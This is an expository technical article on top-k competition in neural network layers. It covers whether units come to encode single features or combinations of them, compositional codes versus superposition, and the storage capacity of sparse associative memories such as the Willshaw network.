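# Top-k competition in neural network layers: one feature per unit, or features encoded in combinations of units

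## The top-k rule and the possible outcomes

An artificial neural network processes an input, such as an image or a piece of text, in a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit computes one number, its activation, from the output of the previous layer. In a top-k layer, the units compete because the layer keeps only the k largest activations for each input and sets the rest to zero. Engineers use this rule to save computation, to regularise training, and to make networks easier to interpret, since only a few active units need explaining for each input.

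The hope of easier interpretation rests on the assumption that each surviving unit stands for one property of the input. The number k limits how many units can be active together, but not how many different properties can activate a given unit. A unit might stand for a single property, such as French text, or the network might encode properties in combinations of active units, so that each unit helps encode many. Which outcome training produces should depend on the number of properties, the number of units, k, how many properties occur together in one input, and the training loss.

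### The rule and its gradient

Let x = (x₁, …, xₙ) be the activations of the n units before the competition, and y the output after it. Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, define the operation unit by unit:

yᵢ = f(xᵢ) if xᵢ ≥ τₖ(x), and yᵢ = 0 otherwise.

Here τₖ(x) is the k-th largest of the n values, and f is a function that acts on each unit separately, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The choice of f matters little. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, compared training with and without a ReLU and found the curves indistinguishable, because the k largest activations are almost always positive. Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, used no f. Selecting the winners is the only nonlinear step in their network, so for any fixed set of winners the output is a linear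 function of the input.

Take a layer of 8 units with k = 2, and an input that produces the activations

(0.3, 2.1, −0.4, 0.9, 1.7, −0.1, 1.6, −1.2).

The second-largest value is 1.7, so units 2 and 5 win and the output is (0, 2.1, 0, 0, 1.7, 0, 0, 0). The next layer receives 2.1 times the outgoing weights of unit 2 plus 1.7 times those of unit 5. Unit 7 contributes nothing, even though its activation of 1.6 is only slightly below unit 5's. If a second input produces the same activations except that unit 5 reaches only 1.5, unit 7 wins in its place with its own activation unchanged. Whether a unit is active therefore depends on the other units' activations as well as its own.

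Three other techniques are also called sparsity. ReLU alone compares each unit separately with zero, so it would have left five of the eight units in the example active. An L1 penalty adds the sum of the absolute activations to the training loss. This reduces the number of active units only indirectly and, as Gao and colleagues point out, also shrinks the activations that remain. Weight sparsity removes connections between units but does not limit how many units are active.

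The rule also determines which units learn. Networks learn by gradient descent. After each batch of inputs, the training procedure computes how the loss would change with each weight and adjusts the weights accordingly. The gradient passes through f as usual for winners and is zero for losers. In the first input above, only the weights into and out of units 2 and 5 receive a correction. Unit 7 nearly won, but its weights receive no correction because the threshold τₖ passes no gradient of its own. Only the inputs on which a unit wins directly shape its weights. If those inputs are a mixture of French text and descriptions of loud noises, the same weights have to serve both.

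A unit that is never selected does not improve. Makhzani and Frey saw this on images of handwritten digits with k = 15. In the first passes through the data, the algorithm assigned single units to groups of training images, much as k-means clustering does. Later passes reinforced those units, while others stayed "dead". To address this, they started with k = 100 and lowered it gradually to 15 over the first half of training. Takahashi and colleagues start with a fully dense layer and gradually introduce the competition. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026), which adds extra penalties to a top-k network, exempts units that no input in the batch selects. These units receive no reconstruction gradient to counter the penalty, so it would only lower their activations and create more dead units. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of units were dead without countermeasures, compared with 7% in their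 largest network with them. A layer can therefore have fewer usable units than its nominal width suggests, and this shortage is itself a reason for features to share units.

### Features and the units that respond to them

A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents or uses, such as "the text is French", but nobody has a fully satisfactory definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three. Under the first, a feature is any function of the input, but this makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". Under the second, it is any property that humans understand, but a network may discover properties that we don't yet understand. They lean toward the third, under which a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably give its own neuron, though they admit that this is slightly circular. The third definition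 is also awkward for asking whether a layer stores one feature per unit or encodes features in combinations of units, because it treats one feature per unit as the ideal and smaller layers as falling short of it.

A unit is *monosemantic* if it is active for only one feature. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, give examples from a small language model with top-k layers: one unit responds to verbs of planning (*plan*, *brainstorm*, *discuss*), another to the moral at the end of a story, and a third to loud sounds. A unit is *polysemantic* if it is active for several unrelated features. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and one in a vision model that responds to both the faces of cats and the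 fronts of cars. A later section discusses the problem of scoring units as monosemantic or polysemantic.

A network uses *superposition* when it represents more features than it has units. The idea assumes that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, the space with one axis per unit. An input with several features then produces the sum of their directions, each scaled by how strongly the feature is present. An n-dimensional space has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. These directions make room for the extra features, but they overlap, so one active feature makes others look slightly active too. This effect is called *interference*. Elhage and colleagues show why superposition may still be worthwhile when features are rare. Rare features seldom occur together, so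 they seldom interfere with one another, and a nonlinear step can filter out much of the small error that remains.

Polysemanticity describes how a unit responds, and superposition is one possible cause of it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, separate the two with a minimal case in which two units represent two features, one each. Rotating the feature directions by 45 degrees makes both units respond to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular, so the features don't interfere and rotating back recovers the original code exactly. They also review work by Lecomte and others, who found polysemantic units even in networks wide enough to give every feature its own unit. The random starting weights happened to place several features near one unit, and the regularisation kept them there. A unit may also seem to mix unrelated things only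 because the person inspecting it lacks the concept that unites them.

Rotation is a less likely explanation in a top-k layer than elsewhere. If a layer treated all directions alike, it could be rotated freely, and asking what any single unit means would be pointless. Elhage and colleagues say that a layer has a *privileged basis* when something in the architecture, such as an activation function, makes the axes of the units special. The top-k rule does this strongly. With two units and k = 1, a feature rotated by 45 degrees drives both units to the same magnitude, but the layer can let only one of them through, so half the code is lost. This creates some pressure for features to line up with units, although a privileged basis doesn't guarantee that they will.

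### Four possible outcomes

Training could leave a top-k layer in any of four conditions, or in a mixture of them.

| Outcome | What one active unit indicates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One feature per unit | One feature, the same on every input | Unit 2 is active for French text and for nothing else |
| Compositional code | One property that recurs across many different inputs | "Red" and "square" are active for a red square, "red" and "circle" for a red circle |
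| Combinatorial superposition | One of several unrelated features; the other active units settle which | Units 2 and 5 encode French text, 2 and 7 loud noises, 5 and 7 HTTP requests |
| Merged units | One of several unrelated features; no other unit settles which | Unit 4 is active for cat faces and for car fronts, and the rest of the layer does not tell them apart |

In a compositional code, different inputs can share a unit, but the unit represents the same thing in each. The "red" unit is monosemantic if we count "red" as the feature, but it is only part of a code if we count "red square" as the feature. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, distinguishes composition from superposition as two ideas behind the older notion of a distributed representation. The next section discusses the difference between meaningful and arbitrary sharing.

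Makhzani and Frey's results on digit images show that k can affect how large a part of the image each unit describes. With k = 100, units learned very local fragments of the image. With k = 40, fewer units were available to reconstruct the same digit, and they learned longer strokes. In both cases, we would expect each unit to be active for many digits. The number of features in the data depends partly on how coarsely the layer divides the input, so it can't be determined before training.

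Combinatorial superposition and merged units look the same when examined one unit at a time, because in both cases the unit is polysemantic. In the superposition row of the table, unit 2 is ambiguous only when read without the other unit in its pair. A merged unit is a case of polysemanticity without superposition, because the layer loses the distinction between the features and no later layer can recover it from this one. Whether merging is a fault depends on the training loss. If cat faces and car fronts require the same output, merging them does not increase the loss.

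### Why either answer is plausible

Let n be the number of units in the layer, N the number of features, k the number of units that may be active, s the number of features present in one input, and w the number of units that encode one feature, so that w = 1 when there is one feature per unit.

One argument for monosemantic units starts from the layer's output, which is a sum of only k weight vectors. With k = 1, only the winning unit contributes to the output. If that unit stands for two unrelated features, the next layer can distinguish them only by the size of its activation. The intuition behind Korznikov and colleagues' model is that each neuron must specialise when the layer is wide and k is small. Shi and colleagues trace a second argument to *Toy Models of Superposition*. If the only constraint is on the number of active units, several dedicated units could replace a polysemantic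 unit, one for each of its features, without increasing the number active on any input with just one of those features. The top-k rule limits k but not the layer's width n, so a designer can add dedicated units by widening the layer.

Encoding features in combinations of units allows a layer to represent more features than it has units. With n = 8 and k = 2 there are 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 different pairs of units. A network that assigned one feature to each pair would represent 28 features with 8 units, and every unit would belong to the codes of 7 features. If N features each use w of the n units, a unit belongs to the codes of Nw/n features on average, here 28 × 2 / 8 = 7. Layers of realistic size have vastly more possible combinations. Gradient descent can find codes that share units in this way, at least without a top-k rule. Shi and colleagues describe a small network, from a study by Ferreira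 da Silva and Heimersheim, in which each feature uses 5 to 7 of 50 neurons and each neuron is shared by 10 to 12 features.

But the 28 pairs work only when features appear one at a time. Two features with separate pairs need four active units, and the layer allows two. With one feature per unit, the layer represents only 8 features but can show two of them together. Representing s features at once with w units each requires k to be at least roughly s × w, unless their codes overlap. Combinations therefore increase N, the number of features the layer can represent, but reduce s, the number it can show together. They suit cases where features greatly outnumber units and few features occur in the same input. If n is at least as large as N, combinations add no capacity and use more active units than necessary.

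The word "sparsity" has misled people here because it has two meanings. *Feature sparsity* means that features are rare in the data (s is small compared with N), which favours superposition in the analysis of Elhage and colleagues. *Activation sparsity* means that few units are active (k is small compared with n), and Korznikov and colleagues rely on it to prevent superposition. The top-k rule imposes only activation sparsity, while feature sparsity depends largely on the data.

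Extreme sparsity does not guarantee meaningful units either. Gao and colleagues consider a layer with k = 1 and unlimited width that must reproduce its input. It can do so perfectly with a unit at every point of the input space. Each unit would then respond to one tiny region, making it monosemantic in a sense, but the layer would be a lookup table that reveals no structure in the data.

### Which systems have a top-k layer

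The most direct evidence comes from hidden layers that learn a task under the rule. The Sparse Transformer of Korznikov and colleagues is a five-layer language model trained on short children's stories. In its main version, each competing layer has n = 8,192 units and k = 8, so about one unit in a thousand is active on each token (a word or part of a word). Takahashi and colleagues apply the rule with k = 64 to the 1,024- or 2,048-dimensional hidden states of larger language models, except in the last two layers. Their ratio of k to n is about thirty to sixty times higher than in the Sparse Transformer, so their models may encode features differently.

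Codebooks and mixture-of-experts models also fit the definition if "unit" is taken a little more broadly. A codebook replaces each activation vector with the best-matching entry in a learned list. The entries are the units, and in the simplest case k = 1. In a mixture-of-experts model, the layer consists of many sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to the few experts with the highest scores. Each competing unit is an entire expert with many neurons, so the claim that an expert is monosemantic is much stronger than the same claim about a neuron. Korznikov and colleagues observe that routing is used to reduce computation, not to make the model interpretable.

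Much of the published evidence on top-k units comes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and it needs the most careful interpretation. An SAE is a wide network that researchers attach to another network, usually one that is already trained. It encodes that network's activations in a few active units, called latents, and reconstructs the activations from them. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4. With the top-k rule, the whole training loss is the squared difference between the original activations and the reconstruction. An SAE therefore learns whatever code best copies a vector that another network has already computed, and its designers deliberately give it far more latents than that vector has dimensions. Monosemantic latents in an SAE show that top-k competition can yield such units when width is plentiful and the goal is to copy. They are weaker evidence about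 hidden layers, which have to produce something that later layers can use to solve the task, often with much less width. Takahashi and colleagues note that when an SAE has no latent for some concept, either the SAE missed it or the underlying model never represented it distinctly.

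## Sharing units by composition and by arbitrary assignment

A unit that takes part in many patterns of activity is not necessarily polysemantic, because in a compositional code it means the same thing in each pattern. In combinatorial superposition, its meaning differs between patterns. Older work on neural codes called both cases "distributed" and contrasted them with "local" codes, which have one unit per thing. *Local versus distributed* (2005) argues that these two terms describe neural codes poorly and suggests that a better taxonomy might help. Olah provides one by distinguishing composition from superposition. He explains the distinction using an example that the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe devised in 1989, in which neurons that are either on or off represent coloured shapes.

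### Five codes for the same objects

Six colours (red, green, blue, black, white, purple) and six shapes (circle, square, triangle, star, cross, heart) combine to make 36 objects, and the layer receives one object at a time. Thorpe's four codes, and a version of the last one that suits a top-k layer, compare as follows.

| Code | Units | Active per object | What one active unit indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
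| One unit per colour-shape pair (local) | 36 | 1 | One object, such as a red circle |
| One unit per colour and one per shape (semi-local) | 12 | 2 | One colour or one shape |
| Two units per colour and two per shape (semi-distributed) | 8 | 4 | One of three colours, or one of three shapes |
| An arbitrary binary number per object (highly distributed) | 6 | Varies | One of many unrelated objects, typically about half of them |
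| An arbitrary pair of units per object | 9 | 2 | One of eight unrelated objects |

The semi-local code is the compositional one. A red circle activates the red unit and the circle unit, and the red unit is active for all six red objects. The semi-distributed code also treats colour and shape separately, but it puts the colours in superposition. Four units, A to D, form six pairs, one for each colour, and four more units do the same for the shapes. If A and B together mean red, A and C green, and A and D blue, then unit A alone indicates only that the object is red, green or blue. Olah regards the pairs, not the single units, as the features of such a code.

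The highly distributed code gives every object its own six-digit binary number, since five digits would cover only 32 objects. Olah calls this maximal superposition. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes theoretical constructions that memorise labels in a similar way, by extracting bits. It describes these as unlikely to arise in training because they often require extremely large or small weights. A top-k layer could not use the binary numbers directly, because the number of active units varies between objects. The pair code in the last row fixes this by activating two units for every object. Nine units form 36 pairs, one for each object.

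The red unit is active for six objects, and each unit in the pair code is active for eight, so counting the inputs that activate a unit barely helps to identify which code a layer uses. The older terms "local" and "distributed" don't identify the code either. Coltheart, in *Grandmother cells and the distinction between local and distributed representation*, counts a unit that responds to every member of a category, such as all hands, as a local representation. By that standard the red unit is local, even though representing a red circle takes two units. Spratling and Johnson (2004), in *Neural Coding Strategies and Mechanisms of Competition*, accept that a network can represent a whole stimulus in a distributed way and each of its parts locally.

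### Generalisation, readout and capacity

Suppose a network trains on every object except purple triangles. In the compositional code, purple stars and purple hearts train the purple unit, while red and green triangles train the triangle unit. The first purple triangle activates both units, and their weights are already suitable if the task depends on colour and shape separately. In the local code, the unit for purple triangles has never been among the top k, so its weights have received no direct correction. In the pair code, training has not determined which two units a purple triangle should activate, and any two have weights learned from unrelated objects.

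Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in a chapter also called *Distributed Representations*, illustrate this kind of generalisation with apes. A network learns that chimpanzees like onions by changing the weights from every active unit. Gorillas activate some of the same units, so the network also begins to predict that gorillas like onions. If it then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike them, the corrections cancel the change to the weights from units that all apes share, and the fact remains stored in the weights from units that distinguish chimpanzees. This works only if part of the pattern is identical for every ape and the rest differs. Among unrelated items, the same transfer is harmful interference. The argument therefore supports compositional codes in particular, although it is usually taken as a case for distributed codes in general.

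The codes also differ in what the next layer can compute from them. A unit in that layer is active when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold θ. It can select any set of objects from the local code. Olah's example is a unit that is active for black circles and white triangles, but not for black triangles or white circles. No choice of weights can do this with the compositional code. Let b, v, c and t be the weights from the black, white, circle and triangle units. Selecting the two wanted objects requires b + c > θ and v + t > θ, so b + v + c + t > 2θ. Rejecting the other two requires b + t ≤ θ and v + c ≤ θ, so b + v + c + t ≤ 2θ, which contradicts the first requirement.

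In the pair code, this contradiction affects even simple properties. Suppose units 1 and 2 encode one red object and units 3 and 4 encode another, while units 1 and 3 encode an object that is not red, as do units 2 and 4. By the same sum, no unit in the next layer can separate the red objects from the others. A unit there can still select any single object, with a weight of 1 from each of the object's two units and a threshold of 1.5.

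Some tasks depend on combinations. Hinton and colleagues imagine a language in which *wig* and *leg* are words but *weg* and *lig* are not. Units for single letters cannot separate the words from the non-words, but adding one unit for *wi* and another for *le* solves the problem. Paul Smolensky's tensor products, from 1990, extend this idea by multiplying every unit of one code by every unit of another. Multiplying the six colour units by the six shape units in this way gives the 36 units of the local code. A layer may therefore contain units for combinations because they are useful to a later layer, even when it has enough units to give each feature its own.

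Shi and colleagues discuss a related finding from neuroscience called mixed selectivity, in which neurons respond to combinations of task variables. Rigotti and others showed that nonlinear mixing increases the number of dimensions in a neural population's activity and makes linear classification easier. Orhan and Ma found that, in one model, such mixing also makes the original stimuli harder to recover. These results need not conflict, because classifying a combination and recovering its parts are different tasks.

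Similar inputs can also share units. Hinton and colleagues consider the position of a point in a d-dimensional space, which n units cover with overlapping zones of radius r. An active unit indicates only that the point lies somewhere in its zone, but the set of active units locates it precisely. The accuracy is proportional to n × rᵈ⁻¹. In six dimensions, doubling the radius therefore multiplies the accuracy by 32, even though each unit alone locates the point less precisely. With one unit per small, separate zone, accuracy grows only as the d-th root of n. Broad zones work when simultaneous points are far apart and when neighbouring points, which share units, need similar outputs.

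Arbitrary sharing makes sense when there is no such regularity to use. The spelling of a short word reveals almost nothing about its meaning, so what a network learns about *cat* is little help with *cot*. For this case, Hinton and colleagues analyse a layer in which every unit responds to an arbitrary set of m words and every word activates w units. A later unit stands for one component of meaning, such as "is an animal", and becomes active only if all w units are linked to it. Let p be the proportion of words that have this component. The probability that a word activates it wrongly is

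[1 − (1 − p)ᵐ⁻¹]ʷ.

The inner expression is the chance that at least one of the other m − 1 words in a unit's set has the component, and the error occurs only if this happens for all w units. With m = 20 and w = 10, the layer has half as many units as words. The error probability is then about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ when p = 0.01 but 0.23 when p = 0.1, so unrelated words can share units safely as long as each component of meaning is rare.

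Hinton and colleagues also trained a network of this type. It had 20 middle units connecting the spellings of 20 words to their meanings, and after long training it produced the correct meaning 99.9% of the time. Each middle unit helped represent many words, even though there were enough units for every word to have its own. So arbitrary sharing can arise without a shortage of units. However, the network had no top-k competition, and its word meanings were random, so they had no structure that a compositional code could have used.

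### How the two kinds of sharing compete

Olah argues that composition and superposition use up the same resource, the set of possible activity patterns. Twelve on-or-off units have 2¹² = 4,096 patterns. If 12 features can occur in any combination, every pattern already represents one of those combinations, so none is left for a thirteenth feature. If items never occur together, each pattern can represent a different item, though a later layer needs a nonlinear step to retrieve it. In general, m units can represent m features that combine freely, or exponentially many in m that never combine.

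Real features occur in only some combinations, so some patterns go unused. With k = 2, the 12 units of the compositional code form 66 pairs. Coloured shapes use the 36 pairs that join a colour to a shape, and the other 30 stay free as long as no object has two colours or two shapes. A network could use one of these free pairs, such as red and green, for an unrelated feature such as French text. The red unit would then be polysemantic, and the layer could no longer use that pair for something both red and green if it later needed to.

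k limits which codes the layer can use. With k = 1, composition within the layer is impossible because the red unit and the circle unit cannot both be active. With k = 2, composition is possible with 12 units. A layer of 9 to 11 units can give each object its own pair, but only if unrelated objects share some units. With 8 units there are only 28 pairs for 36 objects, so the layer has to merge some objects or distinguish them by the size of the activations.

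A larger k can make composition possible again at a smaller width. With k = 4, the semi-distributed code represents the objects with 8 units and keeps colour separate from shape. An arbitrary code also needs at least 8 units, because 7 units with 4 active have only 35 patterns, too few for the objects. Arbitrary assignment therefore saves no units at this k, and it loses the generalisation that composition provides. Individual units are polysemantic in both codes.

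A fixed k also causes problems for composition, where the number of active units should match the number of parts in the input. Spratling and Johnson consider a network with one unit for each letter, in which one letter should activate one unit and two letters should activate two. A layer that always chooses k winners drops some parts if the input has more than k, and activates units for absent parts if it has fewer. An arbitrary code for single items avoids this problem because a designer, or training, can give every item exactly k units. A constant k also simplifies the readout in the word example, where Hinton and colleagues had to adjust each threshold to the number of active units.

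The objection is strongest for on-or-off units. In the top-k layers defined earlier, a surplus winner outputs only its own activation, which may be small but is rarely zero.

### Telling them apart in a trained layer

A simple first test is whether the inputs that activate a unit share a property. A red unit's inputs are all red, while a unit in the pair code might respond to red circles, blue stars and white hearts. The sample should include weak activations as well as strong ones, since Bolukbasi and others, cited by Shi and colleagues, found that the strongest examples for random directions show a coherent pattern about as often as those for trained neurons.

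Failing to find a common property is also weak evidence because, as Spratling and Johnson point out, our language may have no word for what the unit detects. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes four neurons that learn to multiply two numbers, x and y. One way to do this is to use the identity xy = [(x + y)² − (x − y)²] / 4. A neuron that tracks x + y responds when either number is large, so it looks like a mixture of two features, but it can be understood as detecting a single feature, the sum.

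Interventions give stronger evidence, because they test what the unit does. A researcher can take a red square, a red circle and a red star and move the activation from the red unit to the green one. In a compositional code, the network should then treat each object as the green version of itself. In the pair code, moving activation from one unit to another turns each object into a different, unrelated one. The researcher has to measure the effect at the network's output or a later layer, because a unit's direct contribution to the next layer is always its activation times its outgoing weights, which looks the same in every combination under either code. In a top-k layer, the researcher should also make the change after the competition. Silencing the red unit beforehand would let the next-strongest unit take its place, mixing the effect of removing the red unit with the effect of adding its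 replacement.

Removing a unit produces a similar pattern. When Hinton and colleagues removed one middle unit from their word network, the error rate usually rose slightly for several words, and no single word disappeared. The network made 140 errors in 10,000 tests, and in 83 of them it produced the exact meaning of another word. By contrast, removing a unit that represents red should damage the colour of red objects but leave their shapes, and all other objects, intact. Where a set of units encodes each feature, an experimenter has to change the whole set together, as Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did when they transplanted activation patterns in their small network.

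The most direct test of composition is to withhold a combination, such as purple triangles, from training and then check whether it activates the same purple unit as purple stars and the same triangle unit as red triangles. A correct output doesn't show that this layer composes features, since another layer may have done so. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) likewise calls for interpretability work to back up behavioural tests of compositionality. Training a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from the activations, is not enough either. Olah points out that such a probe would find "red" even in the local code, which has no red feature, by adding up the units for the six red objects. Shi and colleagues report a more extreme case from Hänni and others, in which suitable random networks already make every "A and B" combination of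 their inputs readable.

Different units in one layer may give different results, because a layer may mix local and distributed codes. *Grandmother Cells and Distributed Representations* raises the possibility that some brain areas contain both highly local and highly distributed codes, and the top-k rule allows the same mixture in an artificial network. The semi-distributed code can also mislead a researcher who tests only single units. Unit A responds to red, green and blue objects, and its effect depends on which other colour unit is active. Units A and B are active together only for red objects. Their combined effect is the same for every shape, and they should handle a red shape that the network has never seen.

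## How many patterns k active units can store

With two units active at a time, nine units were enough to give each of the 36 coloured shapes its own pair. In a wider layer, the number of possible active sets quickly becomes too large to limit how many things the layer can represent. The limit is instead set by the connections to the next layer, which have to produce the right response to each set. Since 1969, researchers studying associative memory have calculated this limit for random patterns, often under a rule that keeps a fixed number of units active.

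### Counting the active sets

A layer of n units with k winners has n! / (k! (n − k)!) possible active sets. For n = 1,000 and k = 10, this is about 2.6 × 10²³, so specifying one set takes about 78 bits. A single winner gives 1,000 possibilities, or about 10 bits. Restricting the positions of the winners reduces the number of bits relatively little. If the layer has 10 blocks of 100 units with one winner per block, 10²⁰ sets remain, or about 66 bits.

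Two of these sets, chosen at random, share k²/n units on average, because each of the k units in one set belongs to the other with probability k/n. The average is 0.1 in the example, where about 90% of pairs share no units and fewer than one pair in 100 million share five or more. Half of a set is therefore usually enough to identify it. If a layer uses 7,000 random sets, the chance that five given units of one set also occur together in any other is about 2 in 10 million, even though each unit belongs to about 70 of the sets.

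A network can use far fewer active sets than the number possible. Suppose that n² connections, each either on or off, link each active set in one layer to an arbitrary active set in the next. With n = 1,000, the connections hold at most a million bits. Specifying each target set takes 78 bits, so the connections can store fewer than 13,000 links.

### The Willshaw memory

A simple network comes within a factor of two of this bound. Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins proposed it in *Non-Holographic Associative Memory* (1969) as a better model of memory than the hologram, and Willshaw analysed it in detail in *Models of Distributed Associative Memory* (1971). The network has a cue layer and an output layer, here with n units each, and a synapse (a connection) from every cue unit to every output unit. Each synapse has the value 0 or 1 and starts at 0.

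To store a pair of patterns, the experimenter activates k cue units and k output units and switches on every synapse that joins two active units. A synapse that is already on stays on. This is a *Hebbian* rule, which strengthens connections between units that are active together. To recall a pattern, the experimenter activates its cue. An output unit then becomes active if the number of signals it receives through switched-on synapses reaches a threshold, which is k when the cue is complete.

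*Quantum Lernmatrix* works through a case with five units in each layer. The first stored pair links cue units 1 and 5 with output units 2, 3 and 4. The second links cue units 2, 3 and 5 with output units 1, 2 and 5. An incomplete version of the second cue activates only cue units 2 and 5. Output units 1, 2 and 5 each receive two signals, while units 3 and 4 each receive one because cue unit 5 also belongs to the first pair. Either a threshold of 2 or selecting the three units with the most signals recovers the second output pattern in full.

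This way of selecting winners is the top-k rule with on-or-off outputs. *A Comparative Study of Sparse Associative Memories* (Gripon, Heusel and colleagues, 2015) uses a version in which more than k units can win if there are ties. *Structural Plasticity, Effectual Connectivity, and Memory in Cortex* describes winner selection as a common choice in abstract models. In more realistic models, inhibition between neurons keeps the number of active neurons near a desired level.

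The same network can also link each pattern with itself, which *Competitive learning to generate sparse representations for associative memory* (2023) calls auto-association. The network can then recover the whole pattern from part of it.

### How many patterns fit

Let M be the number of stored pairs. If each output pattern encodes one feature, M is the number of features and k is the number of units per feature. A random pair switches on a given synapse with probability (k/n)². After M pairs, the fraction of synapses that are on is

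p = 1 − (1 − k²/n²)ᴹ ≈ 1 − exp(−Mk²/n²).

Solving for M gives

M = −(n²/k²) ln(1 − p),

so half the synapses are on when M = ln 2 × n²/k². For n = 1,000 and k = 10 this is about 6,900 patterns, nearly seven for every output unit. The average unit belongs to Mk/n patterns, or about 69.

Recall at this load is good but not perfect. Every correct unit receives all k signals from a complete cue, so the only possible errors are extra units, as *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* notes. An extra unit becomes active only if its synapses from all ten cue units are on. The probability of this is about 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, for each of the 990 units that should stay silent, so we would expect about one wrong unit per recall. The true average is slightly higher because some units belong to more patterns than others and so have more synapses on.

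Choosing ten winners does not remove this error, because the wrong unit ties with the ten correct ones and a strict top-10 rule has no basis for choosing which of the eleven to drop. Storing fewer patterns does help, with a modest loss of capacity. The expected number of wrong units falls from 1 to 0.01 if the memory holds about 3,800 patterns instead of 6,900, and the average unit still belongs to 38 patterns.

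When k is much smaller than n, specifying a pattern takes roughly k log₂ n bits of information. With half the synapses on and k = log₂ n, M patterns hold ln 2 × n² bits in total, so each of the n² synapses stores ln 2 bits, or about 0.69 out of a possible 1. This is a limit for very large networks. For n = 1,024 and k = 10, Willshaw calculated about 0.53 bits per synapse, or 76% of the limit, after subtracting the information needed to correct the one wrong unit. With about a million units and k = 20, storage rises to 84% of the limit.

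The best k is a compromise. With a small k, each output unit is tested on few synapses, so wrong units pass easily unless most synapses are off. A large k fills the memory quickly, because each pair switches on up to k² synapses. If we allow one wrong unit per recall, then n × pᵏ = 1. Substituting this into the formula for M gives ln p × ln(1 − p) / ln 2 bits per synapse. This is symmetric in p and 1 − p and peaks at p = 1/2, where k = log₂ n.

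The following table applies the same requirement to n = 1,000. The last column uses the exact number of bits per pattern and does not subtract the bits needed to correct the wrong unit.

| k | Synapses on | Patterns stored | Patterns per unit | Bits per synapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 11,600 | 58 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 50% | 7,000 | 70 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 71% | 3,100 | 62 | 0.42 |
| 50 | 87% | 820 | 41 | 0.23 |
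| 100 | 93% | 270 | 27 | 0.13 |

More patterns fit at k = 5 than at k = 10, but each pattern carries less information, and one wrong unit among five is a worse error than one among ten. The total information stored changes fairly little near the best k. *Quantum Lernmatrix* puts this value at about log₂(n/4) for n units, which is 8 for a thousand units and 18 for a million. The memory becomes inefficient when k is far above this. According to *Binary Willshaw learning yields high synaptic capacity for long-term familiarity memory* (2012), the information capacity of the ordinary Willshaw model quickly vanishes if k grows faster than log n.

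The table also shows that capacity is related to sharing. The total information is about Mk log₂ n bits, or n log₂ n times the average number of patterns per unit. For a given n, the approximate formula therefore puts the maximum capacity where the average unit belongs to the most patterns.

Fixing the number of active units helps to reach this maximum. Willshaw also considered patterns whose sizes vary because each unit is active independently. Small cues then cause many errors because they test too few synapses on each output unit. The limit falls from 0.69 to 0.53 bits per synapse, and the best average pattern size almost doubles. A code with exactly k active units is therefore better suited to heavy sharing than one in which k is only an average.

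### Incomplete cues and stricter recall

An incomplete cue reduces the capacity considerably. If five of the ten cue units are missing in the half-full example, the threshold has to drop to 5, and a wrong unit now passes with probability 1/2⁵. About 31 wrong units join the ten correct ones, and selecting ten winners cannot separate them because all 41 have the same sum. The overlap calculation showed that the remaining five cue units almost certainly identify the pattern, but the memory cannot use this information because its synapses record only which pairs of units have been active together, not in which pattern. Getting back to one wrong unit would limit the memory to about 2,900 patterns.

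Willshaw calculated the same trade-off for a million units in each layer. With exact cues, the memory could hold about 2 billion pairs. If wrong units replaced half of the correct units in each cue, it could hold about 120 million, and the stored information would fall from 0.55 to 0.06 bits per synapse.

Gripon and colleagues proved a sharp limit on M when the units with the highest sum win. They assumed patterns with about ln n active units, fewer than log₂ n, and required exact recall. If M is below 0.459 × n²/(ln n)², the network reproduces any given stored pattern with a probability that approaches 1 as n grows. Above this limit, the probability of at least one error approaches 1. When half of each cue is missing, the limit falls to about a third. For a single step of recall from an incomplete cue, choosing the highest sum and choosing the k largest sums have the same effect. In simulations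 with several steps, choosing the k largest sums worked better.

These limits describe very large networks, and real ones can fall well short. In *Memory Capacity of Networks with Stochastic Binary Synapses*, Dubreuil, Amit and Brunel (2014) simulated auto-associative networks that learn each pattern from a single presentation and can also switch synapses off. These networks reached only 20% to 40% of their predicted capacity, and the effect of finite size remained large with tens of thousands of neurons. Dubreuil and colleagues also point out that the Willshaw model has vanishing basins of attraction at its maximum load, so it can keep an exact pattern stable but cannot recover it from a distorted version.

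### Graded weights and dense patterns

The classical comparison is with the Hopfield network, an auto-associative memory whose units take the values +1 and −1 and are positive in about half of all patterns. Each weight is a sum over the stored patterns and can take many values. Gripon and colleagues give the capacity of this network as n/(2 ln n) patterns, or about 72 for n = 1,000. The Willshaw memory holds 6,900, nearly a hundred times as many, though with about one error per recall. Its advantage in information is closer to sevenfold, because a Hopfield pattern carries up to 1,000 bits and a Willshaw pattern carries 78. A Hopfield unit is positive in about 36 of 72 patterns and a Willshaw unit is active in 69 of 6,900, so the Willshaw unit responds much more selectively even though it belongs to more patterns.

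Amari (1989) credits Günther Palm with showing in 1980 that the capacity of a memory with 0/1 weights increases drastically when patterns are sparse. Sparsity does not increase the capacity of the original Hopfield rule. That rule can retrieve only two patterns if 1% of the units are active, according to the bound in *Information storage in neural networks with low levels of activity*. Sparse patterns are mostly −1 in the same places, so they resemble each other too closely. Subtracting the average activity a from each pattern before storing it solves the problem. This gives the *covariance rule*, which changes the weight between units i and j in proportion to (ηᵢ − a)(ηⱼ − a), where ηᵢ is unit i's activity in the pattern.

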